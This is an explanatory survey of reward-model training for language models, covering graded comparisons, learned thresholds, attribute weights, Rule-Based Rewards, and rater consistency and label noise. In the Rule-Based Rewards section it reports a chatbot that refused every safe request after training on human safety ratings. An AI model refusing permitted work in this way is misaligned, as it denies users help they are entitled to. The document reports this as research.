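Rare classes may be a weakness of R4. A clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw, so a wrong label on it affects every training step. Each of forty "acceptable" clips appears in only one draw out of forty. The paper's noise test doesn't cover rare classes because its classes are equally large. The test uses the pendulum task and moves a random share of the clips up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of the labels moved did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved.

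### Graded comparisons

The basic Bradley–Terry loss ignores the grade in a graded comparison. Developers have tried three ways of adding it, which Afsharrad and colleagues describe as heuristics:

- They subtract a *margin* from the difference in reward before computing the loss, so that a "significantly better" answer has to win by more. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, did this.
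- They multiply the loss by a *weight*, so that strong preferences count for more.
- They replace the winner with a *soft label*, a probability $z$ that A is better. The loss is then $-z \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1 - z) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$.

The table gives typical settings. The last column shows the difference in reward at which the soft-label loss is lowest.

| Grade | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Best difference for the soft label |
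|---|---|---|---|---|
| significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A soft label sets a target for the difference in reward, whereas with a margin or a weight, the network can always lower its loss by widening the difference. The developer has to choose the values of the soft labels, margins or weights.

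Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the soft label a precise meaning by assuming that its average value equals the share of people who would prefer A. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it.

Under this assumption, finer grades help because they are less random. Suppose 75% of people prefer A. A label that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.19. Allowing a tie at 0.5 can reduce the variance to 0.06, and using the levels 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 can reduce it to 0.01. The average label is 0.75 in each case, so the network learns the same target but needs fewer examples.

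The experiments fit this explanation. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, a small Llama model picked the better answer 76.7% of the time after training on labels with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. On pairs similar to the training data, the gain was only about half a percentage point.

But Liu and colleagues generated these labels from the scores of a larger reward model, not from human ratings, using a method that guarantees their assumption. With human raters the assumption is doubtful, because how much better an answer is isn't the same as how many people agree that it is better. If answer A corrects one spelling mistake in answer B, almost everyone will prefer A but call it only slightly better, so a soft label of 0.75 would be wrong.

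### Learning the thresholds between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid that assumption by applying the cumulative logit model to the difference in reward:

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma\big(t_k - (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The seven grades run from "B is significantly better" through a tie to "A is significantly better". Six thresholds separate them, and the network learns these from the data, so nobody has to choose margins. In the *symmetric* version, the thresholds on one side of zero mirror those on the other, so swapping the two answers reverses the grade. The *asymmetric* version learns all six separately, so it could capture a rater habit such as favouring the first answer.

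They also test an *all-threshold* loss, which adds up a penalty for each threshold based on which side of it the score should be on, and so penalizes distant mistakes more. In the single-item example with a score of 1.5, the loss for the label "bad" rises from 2.58 to 3.55 because the score is on the wrong side of both thresholds.

#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Doubling every value and threshold has no meaningful effect in UTADIS, but it lowers a neural reward model's loss. In the example with thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer with a score of 1.5 and the label "good" has a probability of 0.62. Doubling all scores and thresholds raises the probability to 0.73, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training example is on the right side of its thresholds, enlarging the scale always reduces the loss further. The loss therefore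 has no minimum, and the scores and thresholds grow without limit.

Contradictory labels would stop this growth, since an item on the wrong side of a threshold costs more as the scale increases. But a large network can often memorise its training labels, contradictions included, so developers can't count on this. Afsharrad and colleagues add a regularisation term, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds:

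$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_k t_k^2$$

Without the penalty, the thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, both settled.

#### How well it works

The main experiment covers three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two training datasets (HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). The symmetric version scores highest overall in 7 of the 12 combinations, one of the heuristics in 4, and the all-threshold loss in 1. The symmetric version averages 71.1% across all 12, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels.

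The advantage is modest, and each figure comes from a single training run. A developer who tried all three heuristics and kept the best one for each combination would be only 0.2 percentage points behind on average. The asymmetric version did worse than the symmetric one in 10 of the 12 combinations, so the extra thresholds seem to hurt performance overall.

Learned thresholds also let the model predict the grade. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. It predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its HelpSteer2 training data, twice the test rate, so it had memorised a good deal. The paper's main text also gives figures of about 55% and 85%, but these come from validation data for a different dataset, HelpSteer3.

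Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether thresholds could be added after training. They trained models with the three heuristics, froze them and fitted thresholds to their rewards. The best exact accuracy was 16.1%, and the best within-one accuracy was 48.7%. However, they fitted the thresholds on the same comparisons they had used to train the models. A network's rewards are usually further apart for answers it was trained on than for new ones, so the thresholds were probably too far apart for the test set. Fitting them on comparisons not used in training would be a fairer test.

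On RewardBench, the symmetric version made 282 errors, while a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433. When the symmetric version was wrong, it preferred the worse answer by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for Bradley–Terry, and the paper concludes that its errors are much less severe. The number of errors is better evidence than their size because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The penalty on the thresholds also keeps the rewards small, and dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would make its errors ten times smaller without correcting any of them.

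#### Noise tests

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels. In one test they moved a share of the grades up or down by one level, and in another they replaced a share with random grades. The table shows the average score on RewardBench.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
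| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label one level did no measurable harm. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors tend to cancel out, although the paper calls this noise "systematic". Moving a label one level also never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. Scores dipped at 75% and recovered at 100%, which suggests that they vary by a few points from run to run, more than most of the differences between methods in the main experiment.

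Random replacement is more damaging, though less than the percentage of labels replaced would imply, because a random grade reverses a preference only three times out of seven. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of the preferences. At this level, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored almost four points lower on RewardBench, although the paper describes its performance as matching the baseline.

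Neither test includes a rater who makes the same mistake every time, such as grading confident answers too highly. These errors don't cancel out, so the network would learn them as if they were part of what the rater values.

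## Can readable weights be learned for a language model's reward?

A neural reward model can score any text but has no readable weights, while an additive value function has readable weights but needs a table of scores. Developers have tried to get both by working in two stages. A model first learns to score answers on named *attributes*, such as correctness and verbosity. A second step then sets or learns a weight for each attribute:

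$$R(x, y) = w_1 s_1(x, y) + \dots + w_m s_m(x, y)$$

Here $s_j(x, y)$ is the predicted score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on attribute $j$. The attributes take the place of the criteria in UTADIS, except that a model estimates their scores and a higher score isn't always better. For example, a developer who dislikes long answers can give verbosity a negative weight.

### Fixed weights and weights that depend on the prompt

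Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built an early model of this kind in *HelpSteer2*. It uses a fixed weighted sum to combine the predictions of five regression heads into one reward. The model, built on Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on three other public datasets scored between 66.1% and 79.1%. The ratings are clearly useful for training, but the benchmark only checks which answer gets the higher total, and many different weights can put the same pairs in the right order.

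Fixed weights are also too rigid, since safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. ArmoRM, a model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced the same month, therefore chooses the weights separately for each prompt. The researchers trained it in two steps:

1. They fitted 19 attribute scores by regression, using ratings from eight datasets.
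2. They froze those scores and trained a small *gating network* on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. It takes the prompt as input and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one.

The gating network doesn't see the answer, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights.

Most of the attribute scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. A developer who gave verbosity no weight at all would still reward length, because the score for helpfulness partly measures it. The researchers therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

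$$s_j' = s_j - \lambda_j\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose each $\lambda_j$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This changes how the weights should be read, because the correction can give verbosity a negative weight even though the gating network can't produce one. For example, if a prompt gets weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 0.3, the total includes verbosity with a weight of −0.42.

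ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its language model and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 model more than forty times its size. But ArmoRM had additional training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variable weights contributed.

Later researchers have mostly used these attributes as a set of controls. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) studies training under changing preferences. It trains a small Llama model on equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM's scores, then tests it partly on attributes left out of training. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2's five attributes to describe different target preferences and tests how well a language model can follow each one.

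### Rule-Based Rewards: weights on yes/no judgements

Asking a grader for a correctness score from 0 to 4 leaves a lot to its judgement. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ask narrower questions. They split the company's example policy on how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests into yes/no statements called *propositions*, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model grader then estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

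The policy's rules use the propositions to sort answers into classes such as "ideal", "less good" and "unacceptable". These are category labels, but they come from written rules instead of a rater's overall impression. The researchers generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights to the resulting order. The weighted sum is added to the reward from an existing model trained only on helpfulness. For each pair in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the loss is

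$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

This *hinge loss* is zero when $a$ wins by at least 1. It plays the same role as the error variables and margin in UTA. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

In this invented example, a user asks for disallowed content, and the answers should rank in the order shown. Only two propositions count, with a weight of 3 for refusing and −1.2 for being judgmental.

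| Answer | Existing reward | Refuses | Judgmental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| The disallowed content | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The loss is zero. If the existing reward model had given the disallowed content a reward of 5, the weight for refusing would have to rise to 6, even though the policy hadn't changed. The weight therefore measures how much correction this reward model needs and doesn't directly measure how important refusing is.

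Mu and colleagues compared three ways of training a large chatbot. Team members judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

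Rule-Based Rewards gave the best balance, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. The F1 score gives the two columns equal weight, so a developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer the safer model. However, after the first training run on the human ratings, the chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation set because the data contained too few low-rated refusals.

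The method depends heavily on the grader. On 518 answers the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

### Rubrics after 2024

In 2025 and 2026, developers applied the same idea more widely, calling it *rubric-based rewards*. A rubric is a written list of what a good answer should do. A language model grades the answer on each item, and the reward combines the grades.

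*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes prompting Llama 3 70B to rate how well an answer followed a given rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1, which made it hard to tell the rules apart. The researchers then asked a yes/no question and used the probabilities of the two replies. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one is misleading when a rule has nothing to do with the prompt, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a question about cybercrime. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.01, rescaling gives 67% for "Yes". The researchers instead used the difference between the two, here 0.01, which correctly shows that the rule hardly applies.

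*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to respond safely, reports that explicit scoring guidelines brought the grader's scores significantly closer to human annotations. Its safety reward is the sum of four parts, three of which have adjustable weights. When one weight was four times as large as the other two, training became noticeably unstable and final results were worse. A developer may therefore choose balanced weights because they improve training, so the weights don't necessarily show what the developer considers most important.

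### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Two people can agree on which route is faster and still disagree on how much speed matters. *Value-system learning* builds on this distinction. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) calls the meaning of a value its *grounding* and assumes that everyone shares it. An agent's *value system* is the set of weights it gives to the values.

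In their example, a route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. This driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and efficiency has the larger weight.

The method learns the grounding from graded comparisons on one value at a time, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. It then learns the weights from the agent's behaviour by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for weights under which the best course of action matches what the agent does.

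The researchers tested it in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table shows three of the 16 agents, with weights in the order given here.

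| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Roadworld | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability, yet the method gives sustainability a weight of about 0.15. The learned weights still lead to exactly the same routes as the true weights, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. But the learned weights would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the driver values, and they get one in twenty comparisons between random routes wrong.

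These conditions were favourable because the comparisons gave the exact strength of each preference, and the method had access to the agents' complete decision rules instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. Real people would provide much less information.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, learns one shared grounding and sorts agents into groups with similar weights. Each agent compares pairs of behaviours overall and on each value separately. The researchers tested it on a smaller version of Firefighters and on a simulated car that has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumps (comfort). The table shows how many test comparisons each method reproduced. PbMORL, an earlier method,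 learns several rewards but doesn't look for groups.

| Comparisons | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, overall | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters, professionalism | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters, proximity | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Car, overall | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car, achievement | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Car, safety | 75.0% | 88.3% |
| Car, comfort | 64.9% | 74.8% |

For the car, SVSL-P and PbMORL are nearly equal on overall preferences, but PbMORL is much worse at learning what safety means. A model can therefore predict overall preferences correctly even when parts of its reward are wrong. Even SVSL-P gets a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong. It also merges the 14 sets of weights among the car's simulated users into four to six groups, and in some runs two groups with different weights produced the same behaviour.

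### Finding the dimensions first and naming them later

All these systems need someone to list the attributes in advance. *Decomposed reward models*, a 2025 approach, need only pairwise comparisons. For each pair, they subtract the network's internal features for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a separate reward with its own weight.

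This can pick up something that no one thought to list, but the directions come without names, so a person has to look at which answers score highly and guess what they have in common. For example, helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have almost the same spread and a correlation of 0.94, so principal component analysis would replace them with their average, which accounts for 97% of the variation, and their difference, which accounts for 3%. The average is easy to name ("quality", say), but it's much less clear what to call the difference, which is high for answers that are more helpful than they are correct.

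Named attributes carry the opposite risk, because a label such as "helpfulness" is clear from the start but its score may partly measure response length.

### How far can the weights be trusted?

Correlated attributes are the hardest problem. In HelpSteer2's ratings, a reward based on helpfulness alone has a correlation of 0.99 with one that weights helpfulness and correctness equally, so it is hard to tell from ordinary answers which weighting a rater uses. The choice still matters because training may lead a chatbot to produce answers that the two rewards score differently, such as persuasive advice that is false. Developers can collect ratings of such answers, or report the range of weights that fit the data, as with the compatible set. Removing the correlation mathematically, as ArmoRM does with verbosity, is less reliable. The correction holds on the reference dataset but not necessarily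 on new answers, and it also penalises answers that are longer because they are more complete.

The attribute scores may also be wrong. HelpSteer2's raters agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness (0.43 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a model has less reliable data for learning to score coherence. But unlike a single unexplained score, a two-stage model lets developers check each attribute against a few hundred human labels, as Mu and colleagues did, and find out which one needs fixing.

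Finally, a weight depends on the scale of its attribute, as it does in UTADIS. Using the same scale for every attribute doesn't fully solve this problem. HelpSteer2 grades helpfulness and coherence on the same scale, but most answers are coherent, so the grades for coherence vary only half as much. With equal weights, coherence would typically affect the reward half as much as helpfulness. Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its attribute gives a fairer comparison. The scale of the total reward also differs between models. *reward-lens* (2026) found typical gaps between two answers of 4 to 10 points in one reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

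A more direct check is to change one attribute of an answer and measure how the reward changes. Adding a lecture to a polite refusal should lower a Rule-Based Reward by the weight for judgmental language. In the full system, the reward would probably fall further, because the lecture also makes the answer less likely to count as "ideal", a class with its own weight. The weight for judgmental language alone would then understate the lecture's effect on the reward.

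## How consistent are raters with themselves?

Learned weights describe what a rater values only if the rater would label the same items in much the same way again. Researchers can test this by showing a rater the same item twice. The test doesn't require a model of what the rater values, because two different labels for one item are inconsistent under any weights.

Few researchers check whether raters give the same label when they see an item again. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) points out that most work on human labels assumes they are stable, although people's judgements rarely stay the same over time. It studies hate speech, where a label depends partly on the rater's emotional and moral reactions. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should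 measure raters' agreement with themselves as well as with each other. If two people disagree but each repeats their own labels, they probably hold different views, but if neither does, much of the disagreement may be noise.

### Measuring repeat agreement

When a rater labels the same items twice, such as 100 answers in the morning and again late in the afternoon, *repeat agreement* is the share that get the same label both times.

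| Morning label | Afternoon: bad | Afternoon: acceptable | Afternoon: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| acceptable | 9 | 40 | 1 | 50 |
| good | 0 | 9 | 26 | 35 |
| Total | 23 | 50 | 27 | 100 |

The labels match for 80 answers, so repeat agreement is 80%. Some of these matches could be luck. If the rater had handed out the afternoon labels at random, in the same proportions, the expected agreement would be $0.15 \times 0.23 + 0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.27$, or about 0.38. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

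$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} \approx 0.68$$

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. A rater who picks labels at random, choosing "acceptable" 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, has a repeat agreement of 81.5% on average. That is higher than the repeat agreement of the rater in the table, but the expected kappa is zero.

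Repeat agreement also gives a rough estimate of label noise. Suppose there are two categories and the rater makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, independently. The labels match if both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. Agreement of 80% then implies that about 11% of the labels are mistakes. The true share is higher if the rater tends to repeat a mistake or remembers the first label.

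On a 100-point scale, raters rarely give the same item exactly the same score twice, so researchers count how often the two scores fall within some tolerance of each other, or calculate a correlation. Correlation doesn't detect uniform shifts, so a rater who takes 20 points off every score the second time still gets a correlation of 1.

### Similar prompts, different scores

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) looks for self-inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this count, 136 of 683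 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) are inconsistent.

Neither figure is a good measure of self-consistency. In PRISM, almost all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, which may be correct.

An appendix reports that 54% to 55% of the PRISM pairs are inconsistent at every prompt-similarity threshold tested, from 0.60 to 1.00. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness. But if the measure captured raters contradicting themselves, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. The flat rate suggests that it mostly captures ordinary differences between answers. The 54% to 55% is also hard to reconcile with the 20% in the main text, which uses one of the same thresholds.

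The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, but in four of them the researchers consider one prompt more harmful than the other. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a fairer test of consistency. In the 281 cases where a rater scored both versions, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

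Similar shares of raters gave very different scores to the two reactor prompts (24%) and to the two prompts about reverse-engineering an app (22%). For the app, these differences largely cancelled out, leaving average scores of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Averaging over more raters would therefore correct for the inconsistency in the app scores but not in the reactor scores. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts.

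### Are some opinions made up on the spot?

The clearest contradictions in PRISM are 44 cases in which someone scored the same answer from the same model twice, with a difference of 15 to 90 points. Because the researchers selected these cases for their differences, they don't yield a rate of repeat agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
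|---|---|---|
| The rater has no opinion but has to give a score (a *non-attitude*) | 25 | a polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| The rater forms an opinion on the spot (a *constructed preference*) | 14 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| The rater misreads the answer or the task | 4 | an answer that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| The rater has a real but unsettled opinion | 1 | a chatbot agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

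People often have no ready-made opinion, so they build one from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call these opinions constructed preferences. The neutral answer about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and a rater who thinks of balance first will score it higher. In surveys that Converse analysed in 1964, many people answered the same policy question so differently a few months later that the two sets of answers were almost uncorrelated.

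If this explanation is right, the usual remedy of treating each label as a true preference plus random error is inadequate. A score for "Hello" may contain no information about values, while the score for the Kanye West answer contains some, but only about one way of judging it. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight scores of the first kind and collect the second kind differently, for instance by having raters score separate qualities.

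The evidence for the explanation is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the content and the scores. They point out that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but this is partly because they used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude.

Carelessness could also explain many of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on content and wording, and persist among raters who pass attention checks. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) suggests that a rater who isn't indifferent may still express a weak preference because the comparison is hard to evaluate. In a case study on perceptual comparisons, response times and gaze provided information missing from the labels about the size of the gap between the options. Recording response times might therefore help separate hard cases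 from careless ratings.

### What filtering out inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their main text that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, but their appendix supports a lower figure. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters, took the majority verdict with 50 points as the cut-off for "harmful", and compared it with draws from the whole group.

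Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. Only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent raters, and they required removing half of all raters, although the paper's discussion mentions removing "only the most inconsistent annotators".

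The paper also reports a 13.19-point difference between the average harm scores of the two halves. Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

This part of the analysis doesn't use repeated items at all. It takes each rater's scores on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divides their variance by the variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random:

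$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near one means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across themes. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts with very different levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Even if two raters would repeat every score exactly, one who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 90 gets a ratio of zero, while one who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 90 to a request for instructions gets a higher ratio.

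Raters with higher ratios also gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. However, permissive raters may simply make more distinctions within a theme, which would raise their ratios even if their judgements were consistent. In that case, filtering out raters with high ratios would mainly change who is represented, leaving a stricter group.

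A demographic breakdown might not reveal the change. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Ratings against comparisons

Raters can also seem to contradict themselves when the format changes. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studied this using answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, raters compared pairs of the same answers and could choose "equal". The researchers converted the scores into preferences and checked them against the direct comparisons for 500 pairs.

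| Scores and direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Equal scores, but a preference in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but "equal" in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The paper reports that human raters' answers in the two formats disagree about 60% of the time, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same tasks on 42,000 pairs, was about as inconsistent. Corrected for chance, the human agreement between formats has a kappa of only 0.11. But the 60% figure counts equal scores followed by a preference as a contradiction, even though a rater can give two items the same score, or the same category label, and still prefer one. The two formats gave opposite preferences, which are clear reversals, for only one pair in seven.

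The person who scored an answer may not have been the one who compared it, so even those disagreements may not come from anyone changing their mind. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Switching between scores and comparisons therefore seems to have lowered agreement no more than switching people did.

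The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 answers to each new question, and human raters judged the chosen answers against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the raters compared answers directly, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the raters gave scores instead, the model trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points and the model trained on scores by 5.0.

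Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the reward model trained in its own format. With only 553 questions, the second pair of gains is too close to show that scores were the better training data, but the results show that a clear advantage for comparisons can disappear when the evaluation uses scores. The chatbots are long out of date, so the effects may differ in size for current systems.

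### Drift and order within a session

In the table of repeated labels, 18 of the 20 changes were to a lower category. Random slips would go in both directions, so the rater's standard probably rose during the day. Repeat agreement and kappa can't show this because they ignore the direction of a change.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens to people who label data for reward models. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that sustained stress or distressing material may shift raters' preferences over time, so the data would partly record the rater's state. They treat such shifts as a possibility that still needs testing and propose an audit to look for them.

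Drift in raters' standards does the most harm when they rate different groups of items at different times. If raters label one chatbot's answers in the morning and another's in the afternoon, a stricter standard in the afternoon will make the second chatbot look worse. Shuffling the answers turns the same drift into noise that affects both chatbots about equally.

The order of two answers on the screen can also influence a comparison. To measure this, researchers show a rater the same pair twice with the positions swapped. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater and recorded a tie whenever the two choices differed. With human raters, developers can randomise the positions so that a habit of favouring the first answer doesn't consistently benefit one chatbot. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models did worse with extra thresholds that could capture such a habit, which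 suggests that it wasn't strong in their data.

### What a repeated item can't reveal

Having a rater label the same item twice can show that their label changed, but not which label was better. The second may be a slip, or the rater may have learned something in between. Repeated labels also can't distinguish a rater who has no opinion from one who forms a new opinion each time.

A small number of repeated items gives an unreliable estimate of an individual rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater is less likely to remember the first label. They say 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough. But if a rater's true repeat agreement is 80%, a test with 20 repeats can easily give any result from 60% to 95%. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to roughly 72% to 88%. This is practical in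 large projects, since a rater who labels 2,000 items would have only 5% more work.

More repeats don't help with a stable bias. A rater who always gives confident answers too much credit will do so each time and get a perfect score for consistency. The same is true of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on". Checking the facts in a sample of answers could expose the preference for confidence. The developer would have to ask raters how they interpret "helpful" to find the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters.

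## How are wrong labels found in large datasets, and does removing them help?

To find wrong labels in a large dataset, developers look for labels that disagree with a prediction based on other labels. The main detectors differ in where that prediction comes from. Developers can't rely on repeated items, which show how often a rater's labels change, because in a dataset of 160,000 comparisons almost every item has only one label. They also can't list the minimal repairs, because a large network can fit contradictory labels.

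### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for data sorted into classes, so the method applies directly to category labels. Suppose raters have called 200 answers "bad", 500 "acceptable" and 300 "good". The method takes three steps.

1. It divides the answers into four parts, trains a model on three of them and predicts category probabilities for the fourth, until every part has had its turn. Each prediction then comes from a model that never saw the answer's label and can't have memorised it.
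2. It sets a minimum confidence for each category, equal to the average probability of that category among the answers with that label. Say the minimums are 0.70 for "bad", 0.60 for "acceptable" and 0.80 for "good".
3. It counts an answer as probably belonging to a category if the predicted probability reaches the category's minimum. If several categories qualify, the most probable one wins. If none does, the answer stays out of the count.

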